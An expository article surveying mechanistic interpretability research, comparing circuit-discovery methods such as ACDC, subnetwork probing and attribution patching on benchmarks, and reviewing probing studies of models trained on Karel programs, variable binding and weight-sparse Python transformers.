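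Conmy and colleagues' ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each node, it corrupts the incoming edges one at a time and computes the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the full model's predictions and the pruned network's. If corrupting an edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge. Otherwise it restores the edge.

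Suppose τ is 0.1. Corrupting the first edge raises the divergence from 0 to 0.03, so ACDC removes it. Corrupting the second raises the divergence from 0.03 to 0.20, so ACDC keeps it. Corrupting the third raises the divergence from 0.03 to 0.09, so ACDC removes it too. The result can depend on the order in which ACDC tests the edges. If two edges carry the same information, corrupting one doesn't raise the divergence while the other is intact, so ACDC removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other.

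Subnetwork Probing decides about all parts of the network together. It gives each part a mask value *z* between 0 and 1 and passes on *z* × clean + (1 − *z*) × corrupted. Gradient descent then adjusts the masks to minimise

```
difference from the full model's output
    + λ × expected number of non-zero masks
```

A larger λ produces a smaller circuit. After training, the researcher rounds every mask to 0 or 1. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) explains how to make this rounding less drastic. During training, each mask is a random number stretched to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and then clipped, so many masks are already exactly 0 or 1. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) introduced the method as a kind of probe, and Conmy and colleagues adapted it to circuits. The node version masks whole components, and the edge version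 masks the connections between them.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the tests with an estimate. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the score of an edge from *u* to *v* as

```
score(u → v) = (clean output of u − corrupted output of u)
               · (gradient of the task metric at v's input)
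```

EAP scores all edges with one forward and backward pass and keeps the *k* edges with the largest absolute scores, whereas ACDC needs a forward pass for every candidate edge. But *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which introduced EAP, warns that the estimate fails when the metric is KL divergence. The unmodified network's divergence from itself is 0, the minimum, so every gradient is zero.

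The same problem arises wherever the output has levelled off. For example, suppose an edge carries 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric equals the carried value up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. Corrupting the edge lowers the metric from 1 to 0, but EAP scores the edge 0 because the gradient at 3 is 0. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean values. With five steps, the points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at 0.6 and 0 at the other points, so the average is 0.2 and the score is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. More steps would bring the score closer to the true effect of 1.

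Missing a single edge can make a circuit much less faithful to the model. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced EAP-IG, compares circuits of about 250 edges on a grammar task. EAP's circuit shares more edges with the one found by exact patching than EAP-IG's does, but it reproduces the model's behaviour much less well, probably because it lacks one edge from the input to the first feed-forward block.

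### Counting true and false edges

Each method has a parameter (τ, λ or *k*) that controls the size of the circuit it reports, so comparing two methods at one value each would be unfair. An ROC curve covers all the values by plotting the true-positive rate, the share of the known circuit's edges that the method reports, against the false-positive rate, the share of all other edges that it reports.

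Here is an invented network with 20 edges, of which 4 belong to the known circuit and 16 do not:

| Setting | Edges reported | True | False | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1/16 = 0.06 |
| Middle | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/16 = 0.19 |
| Loose | 12 | 4 | 8 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 8/16 = 0.50 |

Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate and joining the points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.87. A perfect method scores 1, and a random ordering averages 0.5. Conmy and colleagues instead join the points with steps that rise only at the next point. This more pessimistic method lowers the area for the same result to 0.80, so areas from different papers are not always comparable.

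The area under the curve can also make a method look better than it is. At the middle setting, the false-positive rate is only 19%, but half of the reported edges are wrong. The problem gets worse in larger networks. On the year task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges. If those 68 were the true circuit, a method with a false-positive rate of 1% would report about 320 wrong edges along with at most 68 right ones.

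Scoring also requires deciding what counts as an edge. The methods treat an attention head's query, key and value parts as separate nodes, but InterpBench only specifies whole heads, so Gupta and colleagues count a head as found if a method finds any of its parts. For node-level Subnetwork Probing, they count an edge as reported whenever both of its ends are in the circuit the method found. The method can therefore be marked as reporting false edges between two components it identified correctly.

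### Five methods on sixteen models

Before InterpBench, Conmy and colleagues drew these curves mostly for circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, and no method was clearly best. ACDC had the largest area under the curve on three of five tasks. It did poorly on two small Tracr models with corrupted activations, but recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold with zeros instead. Conmy and colleagues warned that the circuits worked out by hand probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones, so some edges counted as false may be ones the researchers missed.

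Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison on InterpBench's 16 main models:

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Node-level Subnetwork Probing | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Edge-level Subnetwork Probing | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

The effect size is the chance that a randomly drawn ACDC score beats a randomly drawn score of the other method, with ties counting half. So ACDC clearly beats node-level Subnetwork Probing and plain EAP. Its lead over edge-level Subnetwork Probing is doubtful, because an effect size of 0.541 is barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, and a p-value of 0.028 isn't much evidence when there are ten pairs of methods to test. The two numbers only fit together if the p-values come from comparing the methods model by model, although the paper names an unpaired test. In that case, ACDC's lead would be small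 but fairly consistent.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. The p-value of 0.099 doesn't quite support that, since 16 models are too few to rule out a modest difference. ACDC also isn't always ahead. Every method except EAP beat it on the model that checks whether each token's length is odd or even, and nobody has explained why.

### How much of the ranking comes from the testbed

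The small gradients of the InterpBench models may partly explain this ranking, since EAP and Subnetwork Probing use gradients and ACDC only compares outputs. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the gradients shrank because training continued until every sampled swap had the right effect.

Small gradients can't fully explain why EAP came last, because shrinking them all by the same factor would leave the order of the edges unchanged. They more likely shrank unevenly, as in the example of the metric that levels off. EAP-IG's good result fits this explanation because EAP-IG samples points away from the flat region. Whatever the cause, developers of ordinary language models have no reason to keep training until every swap works, so EAP may not come last on those models.

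Later tests support the same conclusion. Geng and colleagues ran EAP 30 times on each of ten other InterpBench models. They replaced the activations outside each circuit with activations from other prompts and measured how often the circuit still gave the full model's answers. The average was above 95% on eight models, but 59% and 26% on the other two. EAP seems to fail badly on some models rather than do poorly on all of them.

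### The circuit track of MIB

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare methods on pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters. MIB stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, and its circuit track (a second track is about variables inside activations) covers indirect object identification, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. These models have no known circuit, so the main score is faithfulness:

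```
f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))
```

Here *m* is the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and for the answer to the corrupted prompt. A circuit with *f* = 1 reproduces the full model's gap, and one with *f* = 0 does no better than corrupting everything. Mueller and colleagues compute *f* for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarise the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, and the circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1. A circuit can exceed *f* = 1 by leaving out components that reduce *m*. If it reaches *f* = 1.2, the extra 0.2 improves its ratio but worsens its distance.

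Mueller and colleagues also trained one model in the InterpBench manner, with a known circuit for indirect object identification, so it is possible to compare the two kinds of score on the same task:

| Method | Known circuit: ROC area (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B: distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
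| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG over inputs does best on average across the whole benchmark, but plain EAP does slightly better on the known circuit. This is another reason to doubt that EAP is as weak as it appeared on the 16 InterpBench models.

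Exact patching, which measures what EAP only estimates, has the best distance on GPT-2 small but scores below random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the method may have been too slow to run on enough examples, and that testing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many at once. Information flow routes, which looks for similar vectors and makes no interventions, gets a decent score on the known circuit but has poor faithfulness. One small model is too little evidence to decide which score to trust, especially when random scores get 0.44 on it. But these results do show that ranking methods by faithfulness may not rank them by how well they find true circuits.

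In a competition on the benchmark, the entries that did well at finding circuits combined several methods or filtered out components with unstable contributions, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

A circuit can also have high faithfulness while merging two mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran EAP-IG on a dataset of half addition problems and half questions about which object is in which box. The resulting circuit in Llama-3.1-8B had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition, so the model apparently handles the two tasks differently. Almost all the edges of the mixed circuit appeared in at least one of the separate circuits. A researcher who thought the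 dataset contained only one task would have reported the mixed circuit as a single, faithful mechanism.

### When the higher-scoring circuit is the worse one

Geng and colleagues (October 2026) asked whether faithfulness at least picks the better of two circuits. They compare only circuits of equal size, because a larger one would have an unfair advantage. For each circuit they compute two numbers on separate sets of 100 prompts. *F* is the faithfulness score, based on the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's. *Q* is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the full model, including the model's mistakes (for the year task, it is the share of acceptable completions). A pair is misranked if

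```
Q(B) > Q(W)   but   F(W) > F(B)
```

so that someone who follows the faithfulness score would choose *W*, although *B* behaves more like the model.

They first built circuits by swapping some components of a reference circuit for components outside it, so flaws in a discovery method could not affect the results. The references came from ten InterpBench models and four tasks in pretrained models, including the year task and Python docstring completion. With resampling, which uses activations from other prompts, *F* misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs in the pretrained models and 0.7% to 16.3% in InterpBench.

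Other replacements can be much worse than resampling. On the year task, resampling the outside activations misranked 4.4% of pairs of altered circuits, while replacing them with zeros misranked 53.4%, about what chance would give. The circuits that zero replacement wrongly favoured were on average 25.5 percentage points worse. But zeros did better than averages in comparisons with the published circuit for indirect object identification, misranking 3.9% of pairs rather than 33.9%.

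Next, Geng and colleagues ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits that each method found:

| Method | Pretrained models, resampling | Pretrained models, zeros | InterpBench, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 44.1% | 7.2% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 37.6% | 2.5% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 39.9% | 8.4% |
| Edge-level Subnetwork Probing | 13.2% | 42.9% | 16.2% |

The misranking rates of 13.2% to 24.4% are less serious than they look because the favoured circuit in those pairs was on average only one or two points worse, and with 100 test prompts, a single prompt changes the score by one point. EAP-IG has the highest rate, perhaps partly because its circuits are nearly equally good and so hard to rank. Some of the disagreement is also expected, since a small change in probability can flip an answer while a larger one does not. The errors under zero replacement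 are more concerning, at least for the altered circuits.

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to what they call context distortion. A circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the network. Replacing those signals changes the conditions under which the circuit works, and some circuits tolerate the change better than others. To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits with a gap of at least half a point. They left both circuits unchanged and restored some of the outside connections to their values in the intact model. For each pair, they tried up to 50 sets of connections and counted a success only if the same set also corrected the ranking on new prompts. They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs.

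Restoring 80% of the rest of the model corrected the ranking of 92 pairs, which is unsurprising because the circuit then runs in something close to the full model. A more impressive result is that 60 pairs needed only about 5%, the smallest amount tried, which was typically the inputs to one component. The search made up to 50 attempts per pair, so it would help to know how often it also overturns a correct ranking.

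A more basic problem with the criterion is that *Q* is itself measured under resampling, so it is another behavioural score and doesn't measure agreement with the known circuit. In the InterpBench model that reverses a sequence, the known circuit gives the full model's answer 97.78% of the time, while circuits of the same size from all four methods average from 98.46% to 100%. EAP-IG's circuits match or beat the known one on all ten InterpBench models. *Q* therefore ranks them at least as high as the mechanisms that the researchers trained into the networks. The misranking rates measure how often two behavioural scores disagree, not how often the circuit with fewer true edges gets the higher faithfulness score. InterpBench's labels could be used to measure the latter.

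### Comparing two extracted circuits

Researchers also compare circuits with each other, for instance to see whether two models solve a task the same way. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in the proof language Lean. They generated the proofs from fixed rules, so they know the structure of each task, though not how the models solve it. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights are zero.

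The measured overlap between the two models' circuits came mostly from how the software broke ties. Many attention heads had exactly the same importance, and the software took tied heads in numerical order, so it picked the same low-numbered heads in both models. The ten most important heads overlapped with a score of 0.666, where 1 means identical sets, which corresponds to about eight shared heads out of ten. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, leaving the circuits and their scores unchanged, the overlap fell to 0.028, which is less than one shared head on average.

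Groups of connections overlapped by 0.163 between the two models, compared with 0.155 for a random baseline. Even two extractions from the same model overlapped by only 0.78 to 0.80, barely above a baseline of 0.75 to 0.77. An overlap figure therefore means little without its baseline. Sheng and Fu recommend that papers report the baseline along with the extraction rule, threshold and tie-breaking method.

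Some of their other findings were better supported. Circuits for proofs that combine two rules contained components that were missing from the circuits for either rule alone. Removing these components from the sparse model cut its accuracy on combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single rules stayed above 99%. This evidence comes from an intervention, so it doesn't depend on the method used to compare two lists.

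### Explaining the components of a known circuit

A method can find the right components without explaining what they do. In June 2026, Khan and colleagues used their labelled InterpBench circuits to test whether a language-model agent can provide that explanation. In their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, the agent receives one of the 84 circuits with a few example inputs and outputs, and has to explain each component and the task as a whole. The underlying RASP programs supply the right answers.

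Khan and colleagues' own agent, HyVE, examines a component's activations, proposes a role for it, and writes code for an intervention to test the proposal. If the test fails, the agent can try again up to two times. It then labels each component with one of five roles, such as "aggregator" for a component that collects information across positions. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the written explanations. Because both models also serve as the agent's underlying model in some tests, Khan and colleagues count only the lower grade, partly to limit any bias models have towards their own answers.

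| Model running the agent | Right role label | Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | Right task description | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

All four models are now out of date, so the scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do. An agent could also get 44% of the role labels right by always answering "mapper", because 72 of the 163 components are mappers, which transform the value at a single position.

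An agent can describe a circuit's task correctly while learning nothing about the network, because the description only has to match the program. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of correct task descriptions fell by only 1 to 14 percentage points. They also let Claude Code, a general coding agent, work on 31 of the circuits without HyVE's fixed procedure. It described the tasks as accurately as HyVE did, but intervened on the model in only 15 cases, and in 4 it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model. The component descriptions are a better test, though in circuits this small, knowing the task already narrows down the possible roles.

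Khan and colleagues then tried HyVE on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers, using reference roles they had established through their own interventions. Some of the circuit's ten components look important but are redundant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the ten correctly and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best explanations on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of it.

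## Small models trained on program tasks

Researchers can also train a small model without specifying its mechanism. They design a tiny programming language and generate the training programs themselves, so they know every fact about the programs and all of the model's training data. Unlike in InterpBench, the training rewards only correct predictions, so the model can learn any mechanism that produces them. Claims about its mechanism therefore need evidence from the model itself.

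### A robot on a grid

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) uses this design to test whether a model that only learns to predict the next token also learns what programs do. The programs are written in Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid with obstacles and markers. The study uses only five Karel instructions (`move`, `turnRight`, `turnLeft`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`), with no loops or conditionals, so each instruction produces exactly one new state.

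Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 texts. Each text contains five pairs of 8 × 8 grids, followed by a random program of 6 to 10 instructions that turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The texts don't include the states in between. They tested the model by giving it new pairs of grids and having it write the program. The share of its programs that produced the right final grids stayed near 10% for the first half of training, reached 25% after three quarters and was 92.4% by the end.

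While the model writes a program, an interpreter can execute the part written so far and supply the robot's exact state. Jin and Rinard trained probes on the model's activations, averaged over all layers, to predict three facts about that state: which way the robot faces, where it is relative to its starting point, and whether an obstacle is directly ahead. The score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

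| Predictor | Current state | One instruction ahead | Two instructions ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2% | 61.1% | 60.1% |
| Probe with one hidden layer | 79.1% | 75.1% | 72.5% |
| Probe with two hidden layers | 82.3% | 79.2% | 77.3% |
| Baseline: repeat the true current state | 100% | 83.9% | 75.6% |

The baseline is given the robot's true state and predicts that it will not change. Only the largest probe beats it, and only at two instructions ahead. Jin and Rinard take this, and the probes' slower decline, as evidence that the activations encode instructions the model has not written yet. However, the margin is under two points, and the baseline is a little too simple. A robot that faces an obstacle will probably turn next, because moving would be pointless, so the current state alone partly predicts the next one.

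Memorisation does not seem to fully explain how the probes recover the robot's state. Every training program has at least six instructions, so no training text shows the state after only one to five. The largest probe still recovers the robot's direction at those points with 87% to 89% accuracy, compared with about 25% for guessing. Its accuracy on position falls from 93.3% after one instruction to 62.9% after eight, which is consistent with small errors accumulating. Some recall does seem to be involved, since the linear probe's accuracy on direction rises from 51.5% after five instructions to 59.9% after six, the first point at which training texts show final states.

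### Training a probe on the wrong rules

The probes could also get these scores without the model computing any states. The activations might hold only a record of the starting grids and the instructions so far, and the probe might learn to execute the instructions itself from its 100,000 training traces, which are labeled with the correct states. The usual control, training a second probe on random labels, cannot rule this out. Random states don't follow from the instructions by any rule, so a probe would fail on them even if it could execute programs perfectly.

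Jin and Rinard therefore kept the activations and changed the meaning of the instructions:

| Instruction | Original | "Flip" | "Adversarial" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pickMarker` | pick up marker | pick up marker | turn right |
| `putMarker` | put down marker | put down marker | turn left |
| `turnRight` | turn right | turn left | move |
| `turnLeft` | turn left | turn right | turn right |
| `move` | move | move | turn left |

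Suppose the robot starts at (0, 0) facing east, with open space around it, and the model has written `move`, `turnRight`, `move`. The three sets of rules give these states:

| After | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| `move` | (1, 0), east | (1, 0), east | (0, 0), north |
| `turnRight` | (1, 0), south | (1, 0), north | (0, 1), north |
| `move` | (1, −1), south | (1, 1), north | (0, 1), west |

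They then trained a new probe to predict the adversarial states from the same activations. If the activations held only a record of the program, the new probe should do about as well as the original, because it would have the same record to work from and another simple set of rules to learn. If the activations already held the robot's state under the original rules, the new probe would have to convert that state into a different one, which should be harder.

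The new probes did do worse:

| Probe, current state | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Jin and Rinard conclude that the model represents some of the program's meaning. However, changing the rules lowers the largest probe's accuracy by only 1.7 or 6.2 points from 82.3, so the probe achieves most of that accuracy even for rules the model never encountered.

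### What else could cause the gap?

The adversarial rules are harder to follow. Four of the five instructions turn the robot and all five change its position or direction, whereas under the original rules only two turn it and two change neither. A probe that had to execute the program from a bare record of it would therefore make more mistakes under the adversarial rules, regardless of what the model had learned.

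The flip rules avoid this problem because they only exchange left and right. But the model's prompt contains the final grids, which follow the original rules, and the model wrote its program to reach them. Those grids can help a probe for the original states much more than a probe for the flipped states. This might explain why the gap grows as the model gets better at the task, since a better model more often writes programs that lead to the grids in the prompt.

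In an appendix experiment, Jin and Rinard replaced the final grids with empty ones and had the model read random programs. The probes now did best on the state one instruction back. There the linear probe scored 60.5% on the original rules and 59.8% on the flipped ones, and the largest probe scored 82.5% and 82.4%. With the answer no longer in the prompt, the flipped rules, which were as difficult as the originals, produced almost no gap, while the harder adversarial rules still produced gaps of 9.1 and 4.8 points.

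The evidence for the paper's conclusion is weaker than its main results suggest, but this doesn't show that the model had learned only a record. Without obstacles, the flipped path is a mirror image of the original, so a probe that finds the original state can easily convert it to the flipped one. Empty final grids were also unlike anything in the training data.

### Latent causal probing

Jin and Rinard raised the problems of difficulty and leaked final grids themselves in a follow-up. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) defines what such a control should measure. Write *acc(A, B)* for a probe's accuracy when the model's training texts followed rules *A* and the probe is trained and tested on states under rules *B*. With *M* for the original rules and *M′* for the altered ones:

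```
effect of training = acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)
measured gap       = acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′)
```

The effect of training is the quantity of interest, because it compares the model with one trained on different texts while the probe's task stays the same. Measuring this effect would require training a second model, whereas measuring the gap requires only a second probe. If *acc(M, M′)* is at least as large as *acc(M′, M)*, the gap cannot exceed the effect, so a positive gap proves a positive effect. Jin and Rinard also require *acc(M′, M′)* to be at least as large as *acc(M, M)*, which excludes altered rules that are simply harder. They call rules that meet both conditions a valid baseline.

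The new baseline rotates the meanings of `turn_right`, `turn_left` and `move` and leaves the marker instructions unchanged. Because this only renames three instructions, neither set of rules should be harder to learn. Jin and Rinard also used random programs and replaced the final grid in the prompt with the starting grid, so the prompt could not reveal the outcome.

They tested two groups of states separately. The training texts could show a state after 6 to 10 instructions as a final grid, but not a state after 1 to 5 or 11 to 15.

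| States | Probe | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 6 to 10 instructions | One hidden layer | about 48% | about 12 points |
| After 6 to 10 instructions | Two hidden layers | about 51% | about 15 points |
| After 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 | One hidden layer | about 52% | about 4 points |
| After 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 | Two hidden layers | about 58% | about 7 points |

The group with the higher accuracy has the smaller gap. This is probably because a robot has barely moved after one or two instructions, so a probe can compute many of those states itself. The accuracies alone would have suggested that the model encodes more about the unseen states.

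The result depends on which rules are altered. Exchanging `move` and `turn_left` gave nearly the same gaps as the rotation, but exchanging left and right gave gaps around zero. Jin and Rinard argue that one positive result is enough, because each gap is only a lower bound on the effect. The logic is right, but a researcher who tried many sets of rules and reported the best one would need to correct for the number tried. Here two of the three sets gave similar positive gaps, which is reassuring.

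This is much better evidence that training on Karel texts taught the model something about what the instructions do. It is not evidence that the model tracks the robot's full state, because a running count of right turns minus left turns, for instance, would also help a probe for the original rules more than one for the rotated rules. Jin and Rinard also did not change the activations to see whether the model would write a different program, so they showed that the states can be decoded, partly because of what the model learned, but not that the model uses them.

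### Following a variable through its assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, did run such interventions. Their programs consist of 16 assignments and a query. This shortened one asks for the value of `z`:

```
b = 8
k = 3
q = b
d = k
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, and finding it takes three steps: from `z` to `q`, from `q` to `b`, and from `b` to 8. The other lines are distractors. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters, 12 layers and 8 attention heads per layer on 450,000 programs that need one to four steps. They generated the distractors carefully because models in early experiments had found shortcuts, such as picking the number at the end of the longest chain.

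The model's accuracy rose in two jumps. For the first 800 training steps it stayed around 12%, because the model had learned only that the answer is a digit. It then jumped to about 56% and stayed there until around step 14,000. During this period the model mostly answered with the number on the first line, or with the one on the second line if there was one. This is often correct because the first line always assigns a number, since there is no earlier variable to copy, and long chains tend to start there. After the second jump, accuracy eventually passed 99.9%. Five more training runs with different random seeds followed the same pattern.

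To trace the computation in the final model, Wu and colleagues made a copy of each program with a different number at the start of the relevant chain, for example `b = 5` instead of `b = 8`. They then ran interchange interventions, pasting activations from the copy's run into the original's run one layer and token at a time, and checked whether the answer changed to 5. The two programs differ only in that digit, so a change to 5 shows that the pasted activation carries the digit or something computed from it.

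When the answer was not on one of the first two lines, the number moved along the chain of assignments. In the example it would travel from the 8 to the `b` in `q = b`, then to the `q` in `z = q`, then to the `z` in the query, and finally to the colon, where the model gives its answer. These are the program's def-use links in order. Wu and colleagues repeated the test on single attention heads:

| Part of the path | Main attention heads (layer.head) |
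|---|---|
| First step along the chain | 6.5 and, less strongly, 7.7 |
| Second and third steps | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| Transfer to the final token | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model reuses one operation instead of learning a separate one for each position in the chain. The signal weakened as chains grew longer, so the evidence for four-step programs is less complete.

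These pastes show where the number goes, but not how a head selects which assignment to follow. To investigate this, Wu and colleagues looked for separate directions that hold values and variable names. They trained sparse linear probes on the activations entering layer 6 and kept 10 directions that predict the number and 26 that predict the name. They then tested whether the model uses these directions by swapping them between two programs. Swapping only the number directions had the expected effect in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did in 87%.

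### The shortcut that stays in the final model

The model still uses its early guesswork after it learns to follow chains reliably. When the answer is on the first line and the chain has two or more steps, the first layer or so copies the number directly to the final colon, skipping the assignments in between. Patching the activation at that point changed the answer more than 80% of the time throughout the rest of training. The general mechanism for following chains developed on top of this shortcut and overrides it when the first line does not contain the answer. It is less clear how the model determines that the answer is elsewhere.

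The model therefore uses two mechanisms for the same kind of program fact. Whether the number is on line 1 or line 9, the query variable gets its value from that number through a chain of assignments, and the model answers correctly. But the model follows the assignments only when the number is on line 9. A researcher who assumed that the model's internal steps matched the def-use chain would be wrong about every program that the shortcut handles. A circuit found on a mixture of both kinds of program would probably merge the two mechanisms, as happened with the mixed addition and box problems in Llama.

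The difference shows in the model's accuracy when the programs change. Wu and colleagues tested the model on programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on line 2 or later. When it was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17, apparently because the shortcut depends on the length seen in training. Accuracy also stayed high for chains of up to 13 steps when the answer was after the first two lines, but it fell with chain length when the answer was on line 1 or 2. The result for line 2 is a little odd, since the interventions suggested that the model had stopped using its second-line shortcut early in training.

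Wu and colleagues also tested whether the model keeps a full table of variables, as an interpreter would. They trained linear probes at the end of each line to predict the value of every variable so far. Probes on the best layer gave the right value for only 30.9% of assigned variables and the whole table for 8.9% of lines. A linear probe at one token could miss a table that is spread over many tokens or stored in a more complex form. But the interventions suggest that the model moves only the values it needs, which is a simpler explanation. If so, the model doesn't use a full table, even though every program determines one exactly.

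### Python models with almost all weights set to zero

Tracing a path through attention heads still leaves a lot unexplained, because each head contains thousands of weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the model itself easier to read. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is non-zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others, though training still determines what those connections do.

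Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that still performs the task well when every other node is frozen at its average activation. A node is a single neuron or one channel of an attention head or activation vector, far smaller than the whole heads in InterpBench's answer keys. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicts code equally well. They then worked out three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day on each.

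One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A neuron in the first feed-forward block responds to either kind of opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

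Another decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, much as `frac_prevs` averages its x's, and a second head compares the result with a threshold. The correct answer depends on a count, but the model computes something closer to a density. If the threshold is 0.15, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, so the model correctly closes a nested list with two brackets. The same two brackets among 40 tokens give 0.05, so the model treats the list as flat.

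The third circuit tracks a variable's type. The code sets `current` to either `set()` or an empty string, and the model must later follow `current` with `.add` or `+=`. One attention head copies the variable's name to the token that holds its initial value. When the name appears again, another head attends to the token marked with that name and copies the value from there. Gao and colleagues present this circuit more cautiously than the other two, as what they believe the model does.

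### How well the checks support these circuits

Gao and colleagues checked that the circuits were sufficient by freezing everything else. They checked that the circuits were necessary by removing only the circuit from the full model, which severely damaged performance. A circuit can pass the first test but fail the second. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which studies a small sparse model trained on children's stories, describes circuits that reproduce a prediction on their own, although the model still makes much of that prediction without them. Like the variable-binding model, this model has more than one way to reach the same answer.

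The bracket circuit passed a harder test by correctly predicting the model's mistakes. If the model averages over tokens, long nested lists and stray opening brackets in a comment before the list should both cause errors. Both attacks worked on the complete model, not just the pruned circuit. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. These errors are strong evidence for the averaging step, because a model that counted brackets properly should not make them.

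This description leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that the model also uses but that Gao and colleagues judged redundant. They removed these and rescaled two of the remaining signals to compensate. They warn that careless rescaling can hide superposition.

They also admit that the circuits don't meet a stricter standard called causal scrubbing, which requires that any node outside the circuit could take any value it normally has, not just its average, without harming the result, and that any two values the explanation treats as equivalent be interchangeable. They didn't rely on swaps between paired prompts because both prompts in a pair use the same variable name in the variable-type task, so swapping activations would never reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name.

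Drori (2026) tested the pruning method more directly in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. He trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. He then used the pruning method to look for a circuit that does an absurd task, following a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". It found a circuit with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. Some nodes also had a different role in the pruned circuit than in the full model.

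In another test, Drori pruned a model on sentences about two people of different genders, where the model has to choose the pronoun for the first person. A circuit could pass by always choosing the gender opposite to the second person's. Many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss gave circuits that failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those sentences right. A low loss and a readable diagram were not enough to identify the model's own method.

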